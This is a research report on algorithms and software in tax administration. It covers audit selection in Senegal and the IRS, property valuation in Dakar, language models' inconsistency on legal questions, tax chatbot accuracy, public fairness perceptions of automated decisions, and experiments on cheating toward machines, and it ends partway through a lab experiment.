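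An agency could catch such mistakes by comparing a sample of automated decisions with the law. In Sweden, Skatteverket judges its casework by whether it is correct, properly handled and on time, and expects automated processes to be stable and reliable. But according to its annual report for 2025, it only began drawing up quality assurance rules for those processes at the end of that year, and it published no test results for them.

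The agency does publish checks on its staff. Random checks in 2025 found at least satisfactory quality in every area of work. Reviews of areas where the agency suspected problems found more mistakes. About 10 per cent of decisions on who had custody of children moving to Sweden contained failings serious enough to affect the child, including wrongly registered custody information. Officials who reconsidered international tax cases often investigated them poorly or gave weak reasons, and they missed the 40-day target in over 70 per cent of cases. Because these reviews targeted suspected problems, they can't show how often staff make mistakes overall. Without similar figures for the software, nobody outside the agency can tell whether it does better than the staff.

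### Valuing homes in Dakar

An experiment in Dakar, Senegal, compared officials' valuations of property with a formula's. Property owners there owe an annual tax based on what their property could earn in rent. Few rents are on record, so officials have traditionally visited properties and judged the value themselves. For *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) worked with the tax administration to randomly assign 94 neighbourhoods, with over 41,600 properties, to valuation by officials or by a formula. The formula combined satellite images with features that officials recorded on their visits. The researchers also calculated the values a simpler formula would have produced from location and built area alone. They compared the results with professional assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties.

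Differences between the officials explained 34 per cent of the variation in how far valuations were from the assessors' figures, so owners of similar homes could get very different bills. A formula that used officials' records reduced the average gap by 45 per cent. A simpler formula reduced it by 56 per cent, doing better because officials had recorded wrong details for some properties.

The officials' errors also favoured the rich. Under the tax code, owners of the most expensive fifth of properties should pay 8.6 per cent of the rental value. The officials' valuations cut this to 1.7 per cent, less than the 3.8 per cent that owners of the cheapest fifth paid. The two formulas raised the rate for the most expensive fifth to 5.2 and 6.6 per cent.

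Officials seem to have undervalued expensive homes because they lacked knowledge of the market, not because of bribery, since they also did so when they were only looking at photographs and had nothing to gain. They also valued the same home 31 per cent lower when the researchers described its owner as retired. People in Dakar tend to think of retired people as vulnerable, but the researchers found that retired people did not have lower incomes or cheaper homes.

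However, officials were less likely than the formula to overvalue the cheapest homes. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest letting officials value the cheapest fifth and using the simpler formula for the rest. The comparison could favour the formulas, because the researchers built them from valuations by the same assessors. But the formulas also did better on properties the researchers had not used to build them, and when the researchers rebuilt them using values from their own surveys.

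### Choosing which firms to audit

Senegal's tax administration has also tested a risk score, and its inspectors did better than the score. Until 2018, inspectors chose all the audits. *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021) explains that inspectors had no guidelines for choosing desk audits, which they carry out from the office. Some picked files at random, and others relied on private information or their own checks of the data.

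The researchers helped the administration replace part of this with a formula. The formula did not use machine learning, partly because the administration wanted inspectors to understand the score and explain it to taxpayers. Four indicators compared a firm's tax returns with information from customs, government contracts and other firms, and six compared the firm with others like it. Suppose a furniture importer declares sales of 100 million CFA francs, but outside records show 60 million in imports, 30 million in wages and 40 million in purchases from local suppliers. Its costs total 130 million, so it has probably underreported its sales and its score goes up. An unusually low profit margin would raise the score by less, because the firm might just be badly run.

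In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas and colleagues, 2025), inspectors chose half of the annual audits and the score chose the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits that the score chose, and those audits detected 47 per cent less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning system would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the poor data.

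The earlier paper suggests two other reasons. Inspectors preferred large firms, and the firms they chose declared about 53 per cent more sales than those selected using the score. Inspectors could also see which cases came from the new method, and they may have put more effort into their own cases because they received a share of the fines and had a good deal of freedom over their work.

The experiment measured how much evasion the audits found, not how consistently the administration treated firms. An inspector who always picks the largest firms he knows may find a lot of evasion but never visit similar firms he doesn't know. The score ranked firms by the same formula, but inspectors still decided which of those audits to carry out, so the treatment of firms was less consistent than the formula.

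Scores may do better where agencies have more data. Using Italian records of sole proprietors, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues estimate in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* that replacing the least promising 10 per cent of audits with an algorithm's choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 38 per cent. The estimate comes from past audits, so it can't show whether Italian inspectors would be as reluctant as those in Senegal.

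### How race-blind selection led to more audits of Black taxpayers

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so race can't be an input when it selects returns to audit. Yet Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that it audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They used about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mostly for the 2014 tax year, and found similar results for other years from 2010 to 2018. They estimated each person's race from their name and neighbourhood, and checked the method on people whose race they knew from other records. The result is a range because these estimates are uncertain.

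Much of the difference comes from the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. The IRS audits claimants of the credit more often than most other taxpayers. But even among claimants, it audited Black people at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Black claimants were also audited more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts, so larger amounts of unpaid tax don't explain the gap.

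The main cause was that, for its main programme of audits of these claimants, the IRS had chosen to have its selection software predict overclaimed credits. People can also pay too little tax by hiding income.

Suppose a care worker claims a tax credit for a nephew who didn't live with her for long enough, and receives 3,000 too much. A roofer hides much of his income, which saves him 9,000 in tax and makes him look poor enough to receive 2,000 in credit. Software that looks for overclaimed credits ranks the care worker first, because she overclaimed 3,000 and the roofer 2,000. Software that looks for all the money owed ranks the roofer first, because he owes 11,000 and she owes 3,000. Both programs would treat every return the same way, and neither would use information on race.

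Elzayn and colleagues found that Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children, while the claimants who hid the most income were disproportionately non-Black. They used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. If the software had aimed to find as much unpaid tax as possible, the IRS would have audited Black claimants at a lower rate than others. It would also have found more unpaid tax with the same number of claimant audits, though each audit would have cost more because business income is harder to check than a claim for a child.

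The prediction model also seems to have contributed, since the difference in audit rates was larger than the difference in overclaiming. One possible reason is that data on matters such as custody predict mistakes better for some groups than for others. The evidence for this is only suggestive because the IRS keeps the details of its method confidential. An audit can be a serious problem for a family even if its claim is correct, because the IRS typically freezes the refund until the audit is over.

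### Equal rules and unequal errors

Even a well-chosen target would leave some disparities, because applying one rule to everyone can conflict with making mistakes equally often in every group. Suppose an agency scores 1,000 claimants in the north of a country and 1,000 in the south, and audits everyone with a high score. In both regions, 40 per cent of people with high scores and 5 per cent of those with low scores have made an error on their return, so the score is equally reliable in both.

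| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People with high scores, all of whom the agency audits | 400 | 100 |
| Audited people whose returns are correct | 240 | 60 |
| All people whose returns are correct | 810 | 915 |
| Chance of an audit for someone whose return is correct | 30% | 7% |

A northerner with a perfect return is over four times as likely to face an audit as a southerner with one. The agency could reduce the northern rate to 7 per cent by auditing only 89 of the 400 northerners with high scores while still auditing all 100 southerners with high scores. But it would then treat people with the same score differently because of where they live. As long as errors are more common in one region and the score is imperfect, the agency will usually have to choose between treating people with the same score alike and auditing people with perfect returns at the same rate in both regions.

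The American case is harder to defend than this one because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who owed similar amounts, and it could have found more unpaid tax while auditing fewer Black claimants.

### Asking a language model the same question twice

A tax formula or a risk score at least gives the same output for the same input. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether language models do too. They wrote 500 questions based on real court cases, each giving the facts and both sides' arguments and asking who should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes chose different sides when asked exactly the same question again, even with "temperature", the setting that controls how much randomness goes into an answer, at zero.

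Models' answers can also change with the wording of a question. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether models would say a legal term covered a particular thing when the phrasing varied but the meaning did not. Adding a negation to a question about whether the model agreed shifted the share of "covered" answers by 44 and 46 percentage points in two versions of the Llama 70B model. A photographer who asks these models "Is my studio deductible?" might therefore get a different answer from one who asks "My studio isn't deductible, is it?", though the answer should be the same.

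All those models are now several generations old. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) describes a test of newer ones on questions about contracts. Each model answered 30 questions 12 times, three times in each of four set-ups. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, gave the same answer all 12 times to 20 of the questions, but four of those 20 answers were wrong. An agency that only checked whether answers were repeatable would have counted those four as successes. The set-up also still affected the answers. Switching from the second to the third changed 24 of 90 paired answers from Qwen and seven of 90 from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

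Real taxpayers also make mistakes when they describe their circumstances. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested six recent models on tax cases in which a fact was missing or two facts contradicted each other, as when someone says she was single all year and also that she got married in March. When a fact was missing, the models usually declined to answer, or at least almost never gave the answer for the complete case. When facts conflicted, the strongest models calculated the tax without warning of the conflict. The same models reported the conflict when asked to check the facts instead of calculating the tax. Adding that check before the calculation led all six models to withhold answers in contradictory cases, with little loss of accuracy in ordinary ones. An agency that knew to look for this problem could therefore fix much of it by adding the check.

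### How much do people disagree?

People are not very consistent either when they interpret legal language. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which studies how to fill gaps in legal documents, people disagreed with one another much more than language models did. The models gave similar answers across model families, settings and prompts. *Prompting from the bench* seems to conflict with this because it found that wording had large effects, but it tested different models and questions.

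Agreement between models does not prove that they are right, because they learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. A person who thinks an official has misread the law can ask for another official to review the case. A second language model might be less useful to her if it tends to agree with the first.

In one experiment, a language model applied the law as written more consistently than judges did. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The versions varied in whether they described the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, while the judges were slightly influenced by them, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to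 Human Ones?*. A judge who responds to a sympathetic defendant might be showing bias, or might have noticed something the rule failed to take into account.

*Generative Gap Filling* also cites a study of parole hearings, in which the share of favourable rulings fell steadily during each session and recovered after the judges ate. Critics have pointed out that prisoners without lawyers tended to have their cases heard just before a break, so hunger may explain less of the pattern than the study suggested.

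### What tax agencies tell people who ask

Official reviews of tax advice have found frequent mistakes by both staff and chatbots. In early 2025, the Auditor General of Canada made 167 test calls to the country's tax agency for the report *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*. Agents correctly answered only 17 per cent of general questions about individual tax. When the auditors tested Charlie, the agency's rule-based chatbot, it gave correct information about a third of the time, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025).

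American reviews are less alarming, but they measured service in different ways. The inspector general, TIGTA, listened to recordings of calls to two IRS phone lines (Journal of Accountancy, *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*). Its staff also visited IRS walk-in centres unannounced (Bramwell 2026, *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*).

| Who gave the help | What reviewers tested | Result |
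|---|---|---|
| Canadian phone agents | Questions on individual tax | 17% accurate |
| Canadian phone agents | Questions on benefits | 56% accurate |
| Canadian phone agents | Questions on business tax | 54% accurate |
| Canadian chatbot | Tax questions | About a third correct |
| IRS phone staff | 200 recorded calls | 26% of callers did not get good service |
| IRS walk-in centres | 91 visits | Not fully helped on 30 visits |

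Charlie appears to have done better than the agents on individual tax and worse on the other two subjects, but the comparison is only rough if the questions were different. A chatbot that is wrong two-thirds of the time performs poorly, even if it makes the same errors for everyone.

Nobody has a comparable figure for the chatbot that the IRS uses to help people who owe tax. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) found that the IRS had never assessed the chatbot's accuracy or effectiveness. The chatbot gives preprogrammed answers, so it should respond the same way to anyone who types the same words. But the inspectors found 29 responses that did not give enough information and 44 keywords or questions that the chatbot failed to recognise. Records of chats with human staff were also unreliable, showing one employee handling 603 conversations at once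 when the system allows only three. The IRS agreed to all nine of TIGTA's recommendations.

Even an accurate chatbot has to shorten the law, and the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky warn that this can misstate it. They call official guidance "simplexity" when it makes complicated law sound simple without telling readers what it leaves out. For example, guidance might tell people that they can deduct the cost of a room at home only if they use it exclusively for work. US law makes an exception for some people who look after children at home, so a childminder who trusts the short version may pay too much tax. Someone with an accountant is much more likely to hear about the exception. Other simplifications may lead people to pay too little, and they will usually still owe the rest because informal advice does not bind the IRS.

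Generative chatbots could reduce this problem by asking the childminder what she uses the room for. They could also spread it further if they rely on web pages that simplify the law. The Canada Revenue Agency told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that its generative chatbot would soon draw on more than 18,000 of its web pages, up from 6,000. If one of those pages leaves out an exception, the chatbot may leave it out for everyone who asks.

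## How do citizens judge decisions made by algorithms?

Few taxpayers will see test results for their tax agency's software, so their view of it depends mostly on what they imagine it does. Researchers study such views mainly with vignette experiments. People rate software as less fair than officials in some of these experiments and fairer in others, but the differences are usually small.

### How a vignette experiment works

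Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed 1,198 people in Britain about tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. They registered their main predictions in advance, so they could not change them to fit the results.

Wuttke and colleagues show each survey respondent three topics in random order, with one of five descriptions of each topic chosen at random. After reading about a topic, such as tax, for at least 30 seconds, respondents rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree that they can trust the government to act in citizens' best interests and, separately, to make quick and good decisions. The researchers average the two ratings to measure trust. They measure perceived loss of control with two more statements, that the country is losing control over important government decisions and that anonymous forces make decisions that affect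 the respondent's life.

The table summarises the five tax descriptions and gives the average answers of the people who read each one.

| Description | What the respondent imagines | Trust | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | Officials check returns by hand, sometimes make mistakes and often pay refunds late | 3.31 | 3.98 |
| Efficient AI | AI checks each return in seconds, refunds arrive much sooner and costs fall | 3.72 | 4.33 |
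| Efficient AI, but the agency depends on it | The agency has laid off so many auditors that it can hardly correct the AI or return to manual checks | 2.76 | 5.48 |
| Efficient AI, but people can't contest it | Officials approve the AI's decisions unread, and people usually have to sue to get a human review | 2.74 | 5.42 |
| Efficient AI, but nobody can assess it | The manufacturer keeps the criteria secret and the AI gives no reasons | 2.66 | 5.48 |

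About 240 people read each tax description. Chance decided who read which, so differences between the average answers should come from the descriptions.

Across all three topics, the efficient AI raised trust by 0.5 points but also the feeling of lost control by 0.36. When a risk was mentioned, trust fell to about half a point below the level for officials, and the feeling of lost control rose by 1.2 to 1.3 points. Among people who read about officials, 45 per cent wanted the state to use more AI, while 66 to 71 per cent of those who read about a risk wanted it to use less.

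Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". They suggest that governments may gain trust through efficiency at first, then lose it as people learn about the drawbacks. The experiment did not follow participants over time, so it tests only how people react when told about those drawbacks.

The wording also explains some of the results. The first description presents officials as slow and careless, and no participants read about officials who paid refunds quickly, so the 0.5-point gain measures the effect of replacing a poor office with a good machine. The risk descriptions were close to worst cases, and one ended by calling the tax office a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No description combined AI with a working appeal process, so the experiment cannot show whether safeguards would restore trust.

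The study also can't show which risk matters most, because in a pre-test with 301 people, each risk description raised all three worries. The description about contesting decisions lowered people's belief that they could effectively challenge the state by 0.90 points, but the ones about secrecy and dependency also lowered it, by 0.80 and 0.69 points.

The pattern was weakest for welfare, where two of the three risks did not reduce trust significantly below the level for officials. This may be because a flawed algorithm did not seem much worse than the welfare officials in the description, who took four to six weeks to process an ordinary application, leaving some applicants in hardship.

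### Officials, software or both?

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 Americans about three kinds of prediction: where violent crime was likely, which school applicants would graduate, and where refugees would find jobs. Each person read about the same procedure in all three settings and rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7. The procedures differed only in who or what did the work, and the descriptions left out the quality of the service.

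| Procedure | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Software, with an official who always analyses the case too | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| An official alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Software, with an official who only sometimes analyses the case | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Software alone, with nobody able to override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

All four procedures scored above the midpoint of 4, so respondents didn't reject any of them outright. The gap between an official and software alone was small. If we paired a random person who read about the official with a random person who read about the software, the first would give the higher fairness rating about 54 per cent of the time, with ties split evenly. For the widest gap, between software with a fully involved official and software alone, the figure would be about 59 per cent.

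People preferred the procedure with a fully involved official largely because they expected it to be more accurate. Their dislike of software alone had little to do with expected accuracy and remained after Hermstrüwer and Langenbach controlled for it. A tax agency might therefore still face some resistance even if it proved that its software made fewer mistakes than its staff.

Respondents saw no significant difference in fairness between an official working alone and an official who usually just followed the software. The British respondents reacted much worse to officials who approved decisions without reading them, but Wuttke and colleagues had described those officials as overwhelmed by the workload and unable to correct mistakes. People may accept light human oversight when it is described neutrally but resent it when they are told what can go wrong.

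The American sample came from an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Almost two-thirds of the participants were men, and most had a degree, so the exact ratings may not hold for the whole country.

People seem to object more when software makes a political choice. In April 2019, researchers showed 572 members of a German volunteer panel the same pie chart of the European Union's budget. Some read that politicians had set the budget, as they do now. Others imagined that software had set it alone, or that politicians had chosen from the software's proposals. Those who imagined software deciding alone were less willing to accept the budget, by about 0.35 points on a five-point scale. They also rated the process less fair and appropriate, by about the same amount.

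The mixed procedure did as well as politicians alone on both counts. But respondents thought it gave citizens less say (by 0.26 points), and software alone even less (by 0.49 points). Politicians scored only 1.90 on this measure, so people preferred them even though they didn't think politicians listened much to the public.

### When people expect software to be fairer

Researchers in Belgium have studied how people judge the use of AI in audit selection, the task closest to this report's main subject. Decuypere and Van de Vijver (2023), in *Survey experiment*, asked 2,366 people to imagine that the tax administration was choosing 100 people to check for fraud. An AI system chose 20, 50 or 80 of them using information about past fraudsters, and auditors chose the rest from experience.

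| Choices made by AI | "Free of bias" rating | Consistency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 4.42 | 4.36 |
| 50 of 100 | 4.63 | 4.47 |
| 80 of 100 | 4.82 | 4.64 |

On a seven-point scale, ratings rose by about a third of a standard deviation for freedom from bias and by a little under a quarter of one for consistency. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. In an earlier pilot with students and tax professionals, the rating for freedom from bias rose more, from 3.87 to 4.88.

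These are only parts of fairness. When Decuypere and Van de Vijver asked people whether the procedure was fair in general, the share of choices made by AI had no significant effect on their answers. On average, people wanted AI and auditors to each make half of the choices, but their preferences varied widely. They seem to have believed that AI would be more even-handed, but not that the tax administration should give it most of the work.

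More AI improved the ratings most among people who distrusted the tax administration. Ratings also rose among people who trusted it, but by less, probably because they already thought the auditors were unbiased and replacing them offered less improvement. If that holds elsewhere, an agency as trusted as Sweden's would gain less from automation than one that many people suspect of favouritism. But the difference was small, and the data come from one region. Decuypere and Van de Vijver (2024), in *Fairness perceptions of AI use by tax administration*, describe the sample as representative of Flanders but also as a convenience sample from a panel of 100,000 people.

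The Flemish respondents were judging what they expected AI to do, and nobody told them about outcomes like those at the American tax agency. The agency's software for selecting audits applied one method to everyone, yet it led to far more audits of Black taxpayers.

A Dutch survey also found support for AI, though less than its summary suggests. Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese (2020), in *Who is the fairest of them all?*, asked a representative sample of 958 adults whether a human or "artificial intelligence/computer" would make a fairer decision, and let them answer in their own words. They report that most people chose AI, which received 54 per cent of the clear answers, compared with 33 per cent for humans. But 30 per cent of respondents gave no clear answer, so only 38 per cent of the whole sample chose AI and 23 per cent chose humans. The rest mostly said it depended on the circumstances.

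Some respondents explained their choice by citing human emotions, others AI's reliance on data and calculation, and others the programmer's role. The question did not specify a decision, so the results may combine answers about speeding fines with answers about custody cases.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict between findings comes from differences in the questions researchers ask. Asking whether a decision is free of bias favours software, because people associate bias with human beings. Asking whether it is fair may also make people consider whether anyone would listen to them. Someone can consistently believe that a program is impartial and that using it is a poor way to treat people.

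People's judgments also depend on the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2018 experiment by Lee in which Americans judged human and algorithmic decisions about equally fair when the task was mechanical, such as scheduling work. They thought algorithms were less fair at tasks such as hiring or evaluating employees, and some described machine evaluation as dehumanising. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study of public employees by Nagtegaal that found a preference for software on simple tasks and for humans on complex ones. People might therefore welcome software that checks a tax return for a misplaced decimal point but object to software that decides whether a photographer's studio is a business expense, which is a less mechanical task.

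Researchers disagree about how the stakes of a decision affect people's views of algorithms. *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?* reports experiments in a national US survey in which people accepted algorithms more readily for decisions meant to help someone than for decisions meant to punish, and more readily for judging groups than individuals. This suggests that software that tells people about an unclaimed tax credit should meet less resistance than software that accuses someone of fraud. But Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Araujo and colleagues in which people thought algorithms were fairer than humans when the consequences were severe, such as a prosecutor's decision on criminal charges rather than an official's parking fine. The two sets of experiments measured different things in different settings, and nobody seems to have tested the explanations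 against each other.

How people judge an algorithm may depend as much on the human alternative as on the algorithm itself. In an experiment by Miller and Keiser, Black participants preferred automatic red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local police employed few Black officers. This fits the Flemish finding that software gains most among people who distrust officials. Researchers can therefore make the same program look better or worse by changing the official they compare it with.

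Differences between countries are harder to isolate because researchers in each country usually choose their own task and wording. Comparing Dutch approval of "artificial intelligence" with German doubts about an EU budget written by software, for example, reveals little about how the Dutch and Germans differ. According to the same review, evidence on perceived fairness also comes almost entirely from Western democracies. In countries where people expect officials to ask for bribes, an incorruptible program might look much better than it does in any of these surveys.

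### Personal experience and factual information

People's opinions about algorithms are not very settled. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (2025), a German study, cites research in which people's acceptance of AI depended on their existing beliefs, such as whether it threatened their values or whether they could trust the companies that build it. If those beliefs were fixed, good service and new evidence would change few minds.

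*Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (King's College London, 2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv with more than 1,500 American online workers. Either an algorithm or a human manager, chosen at random, assigned each worker to a job that paid $3 or a less attractive one that paid $1. Each worker classified expert comments about either the benefits of AI, its risks or, for comparison, the fashion industry. Days later, a survey that appeared to come from a different employer asked the workers whether governments should use AI in areas such as policing and welfare.

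Having an algorithm as a boss did not change the workers' views on that question, even when it gave them the worse job, but reading the comments did. Sceptics became more supportive after reading that AI could make decisions more accurate and consistent, while reading about risks such as racial bias reduced support. These changes were still visible days later and occurred even when the comments contradicted a worker's earlier opinion.

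Being passed over for a $3 job is a mild grievance, and a person who wrongly loses a housing benefit may generalise from the experience much more readily. Still, the result helps to explain the British experiment, in which Wuttke and colleagues moved trust up or down by about half a point with a paragraph, because many people have not yet formed a firm view. A government might raise trust with facts about accuracy and consistency, but newspaper reports of errors could lower it just as easily.

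### Do reasons narrow the gap?

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested whether people would mind automation less if the decision came with reasons. They gave 4,250 people in Germany official decisions about a nursery place, a university application and an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister. Some decisions carried an official's signature, and others a statement that the process had been fully automated. Each person also saw one of five kinds of explanation.

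In the nursery example, a mother wants a bilingual nursery within walking distance and is refused. The table summarises the wording of all three decisions and compares their fairness ratings with that of an official's decision given without reasons. The ratings use a seven-point scale, and the figures are adjusted for age, gender, education and parenthood.

| Reasons given | Nursery example | Official | Automated | Gap |
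|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | We can't offer you a place | 0 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| Reference to the rules | We followed the applicable regulations | +0.40 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
| The rule itself | We allocate places by capacity, distance and starting date | +0.34 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| What would have changed the result | You might have had an offer if you had considered nurseries further away | +0.74 | +0.53 | 0.21 |
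| Why this result | The nurseries you chose have no free places | +0.82 | +0.64 | 0.19 |

Giving a specific reason raised ratings of automated decisions more than ratings of officials' decisions, so the gap between them fell from 0.58 to about 0.2 points. The gap nearly disappeared for university admissions (0.06 to 0.08 points) and remained clearest for nurseries (0.26 to 0.36 points).

Giving a specific reason also mattered more than who made the decision. An automated decision with a specific reason scored 0.64 points higher than an official's decision without one. An agency that replaced officials' unexplained letters with well-explained automated ones would probably seem fairer, but replacing officials' well-explained letters with unexplained automated ones could lower its rating by about 1.4 points.

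People rated decisions as 0.3 to 0.4 points fairer when they merely cited "applicable regulations" than when they gave no reason. Such a reference, like the claims of openness that Swedish researchers tested, can make a decision more acceptable without telling anyone much about it.

Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons themselves and gave the same ones for decisions by officials and by software. Real software may not be able to produce such reasons. A program that counts the nights a child spends with each parent can print the count and the rule, but many machine-learning systems do not identify what caused an individual result, and the most complex are very hard to explain. An agency could still generate a convincing reason unrelated to how the system reached its decision. The experiment suggests that people would probably rate a letter giving that reason as highly as an honest one.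 The European Union's AI Act gives people affected by some high-risk AI decisions a right to a meaningful explanation, but it does not settle which kind of explanation they should receive.

### Explanations and access to the system

Transparency laws often emphasise information about the whole system, which differs from an explanation of one person's case, like the one the nursery applicant received. Decuypere and Van de Vijver told some respondents whether the tax administration was open about the data its AI used, and gave others a reason as well, for example that secrecy would stop people from evading detection. Neither the information nor the reason affected how fair people thought the audits were.

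Grimmelikhuijsen found in 2023 that explaining an automated decision raised trust more than giving access to the algorithm did. This is unsurprising if access means seeing the code, which most people can't read. Publishing the code could still help indirectly, because a journalist or lawyer might find a mistake in it and report it. Explanations can also be too long or complicated. Henning and Langenbach cite research by Kizilcec in which too much information reduced trust in automated decisions.

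The kind of explanation may matter less when software only gives advice. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) tested a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give the public recommendations, in two surveys with 717 and 1,005 people. It found that any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation, whether it described the procedure, the reasoning or both. The paper suggests that people may appreciate the effort made to explain. A person can ignore advice, but the mother who was refused a nursery place needs to know what to do next. That may be why the content of the reasons mattered more in the German experiment.

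### Human review and the right to object

Human involvement also improves ratings. In the American experiment, adding an official who always analysed the case raised fairness ratings by 0.56 points compared with software alone, while adding one who only sometimes did so raised them by 0.20. But if an official has to repeat every analysis, the agency saves little work, so this may only be practical for a small number of serious decisions. Giving specific reasons takes much less work once the software can produce them, and the German ratings suggest that they have a similar effect.

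Another option is to let people respond to the software. Henning and Langenbach cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which giving people a hearing raised the perceived fairness of automated legal decisions. In Tyler's Chicago interviews about officials, people likewise cared about having a chance to state their case. The experiment's result also fits the sharp reaction in Britain to a system that people could contest only by going to court.

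Most of this evidence concerns whether people like the idea of an appeal, not whether they would use one. *Algorithmic Inequality, Contestability, and Policy Support* (Pignataro, 2026) sets out a registered plan to measure use among about 12,000 people in Italy. Participants would imagine applying for a public voucher that software awards or refuses, then decide whether to spend tickets for a real-money lottery on an explanation, an appeal or an independent audit. Pignataro expects these safeguards to limit the loss of support that follows when people learn about unequal error rates. He also expects that they could widen inequality if some people find it harder to appeal. For example, someone with an accountant can contest a wrong tax bill more easily than someone working two jobs.

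### From imagined decisions to obedience

In nearly all of these experiments, people gave opinions about imagined decisions. Reactions to real ones could be weaker, since a taxpayer whose refund arrives in three days may never ask what checked her return. They could also be much stronger, because someone who loses a benefit has months to think about who made the decision.

The earlier research on policing gives a rough idea of what such opinions could do to compliance. Across many surveys, legitimacy and compliance had a correlation of 0.14. The risk descriptions in the British experiment lowered trust by about 0.5 points, or 0.35 standard deviations. Suppose that trust works like legitimacy and that the whole correlation is causal, which is generous. Compliance would then fall by

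0.35 × 0.14 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations.

If 80 per cent of people normally comply, that is about two percentage points. The difference between an official and software alone in the American experiment was much smaller, equivalent to about half a point if the correlation of 0.10 between procedural justice and compliance applies. The simpler Belgian payment reminder raised prompt payment by about ten points. On these figures, confusing wording in an automated letter could reduce tax compliance more than the fact that software wrote it.

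This calculation assumes that software affects behaviour only by changing opinions. The findings on the American workers give some reason to doubt this, because having an algorithm as a boss affected their job satisfaction and how well they worked but not their views on AI in government.

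## Do people cheat more when a machine checks them?

Laboratory experiments test behaviour more directly than surveys, because participants can cheat and keep the money. In most of these experiments, people cheated more often or by larger amounts when they thought they were dealing with a machine. The difference shrinks or disappears when people know how likely they are to lose money by lying.

### Lying when nobody can find out

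In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2022), Alain Cohn, Tobias Gesche and Michel Maréchal gave people a chance to earn money by misreporting coin tosses that nobody else saw. According to Murakami and Taguchi's *Does machine interaction encourage tax compliance?* (2022), the participants cheated about three times as much when they reported to a machine as when they reported to a person, whether or not the machine had human-like abilities. People who reported to a person were especially reluctant to claim suspicious results. For example, at least nine heads in ten tosses happens by chance only about once in a hundred tries, and someone who claims it may not want another person to notice how unlikely it is.

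When Cohn and colleagues let participants choose between reporting to a person and reporting to a machine, those who cheated preferred the machine. If taxpayers behave the same way, an agency that offers both a counter and an online form may find more false claims on the form, partly because dishonest people choose it.

The usual explanation is that liars may worry about looking dishonest to the person listening, in addition to feeling guilty or fearing punishment. A machine forms no opinion of their character, so that worry largely goes away. Two other experiments support this explanation. Biener and Waeber found that people reported random draws more honestly to a person than to a chatbot. LaMothe and Bobek found that people were more willing to misreport their taxes to software than to a human professional, because they had less sense of someone being there.

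Being watched by a machine can still have some of the effect of being watched by a person. Protte and Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. algorithmic auditors*, cite experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar that seemed aware of the situation than when alone, even though it could not intervene.

### When the checker can punish

Tax agencies can check what people tell them, so experiments without checks exaggerate how freely people can lie. Protte and Djawadi included checks and penalties in an experiment with 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany in December 2023. Each student privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number on a computer. One student in each session won €15 times the number they reported, and the others received €7.50 each.

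The winner's report then went through two lotteries. The higher the reported number, the more likely a check of the card. If the card did not match the report, a second lottery decided whether to penalise the winner, and larger lies were more likely to fail it. For a student who drew a and reported a higher number r, the chance of a penalty was

r/10 × (r − a)/r = (r − a)/10.

The researchers had secretly filled the urn so that 95 of the 100 cards showed a 2. Every student but one drew a 2, which let the researchers see who had lied. A penalised student who had drawn a 2 received €15.

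| Number reported after drawing a 2 | Chance of a penalty | Prize without a penalty | Average prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the truth) | 0% | €30 | €30 |
| 3 | 10% | €45 | €42 |
| 4 | 20% | €60 | €51 |
| 5 | 30% | €75 | €57 |
| 6 | 40% | €90 | €60 |

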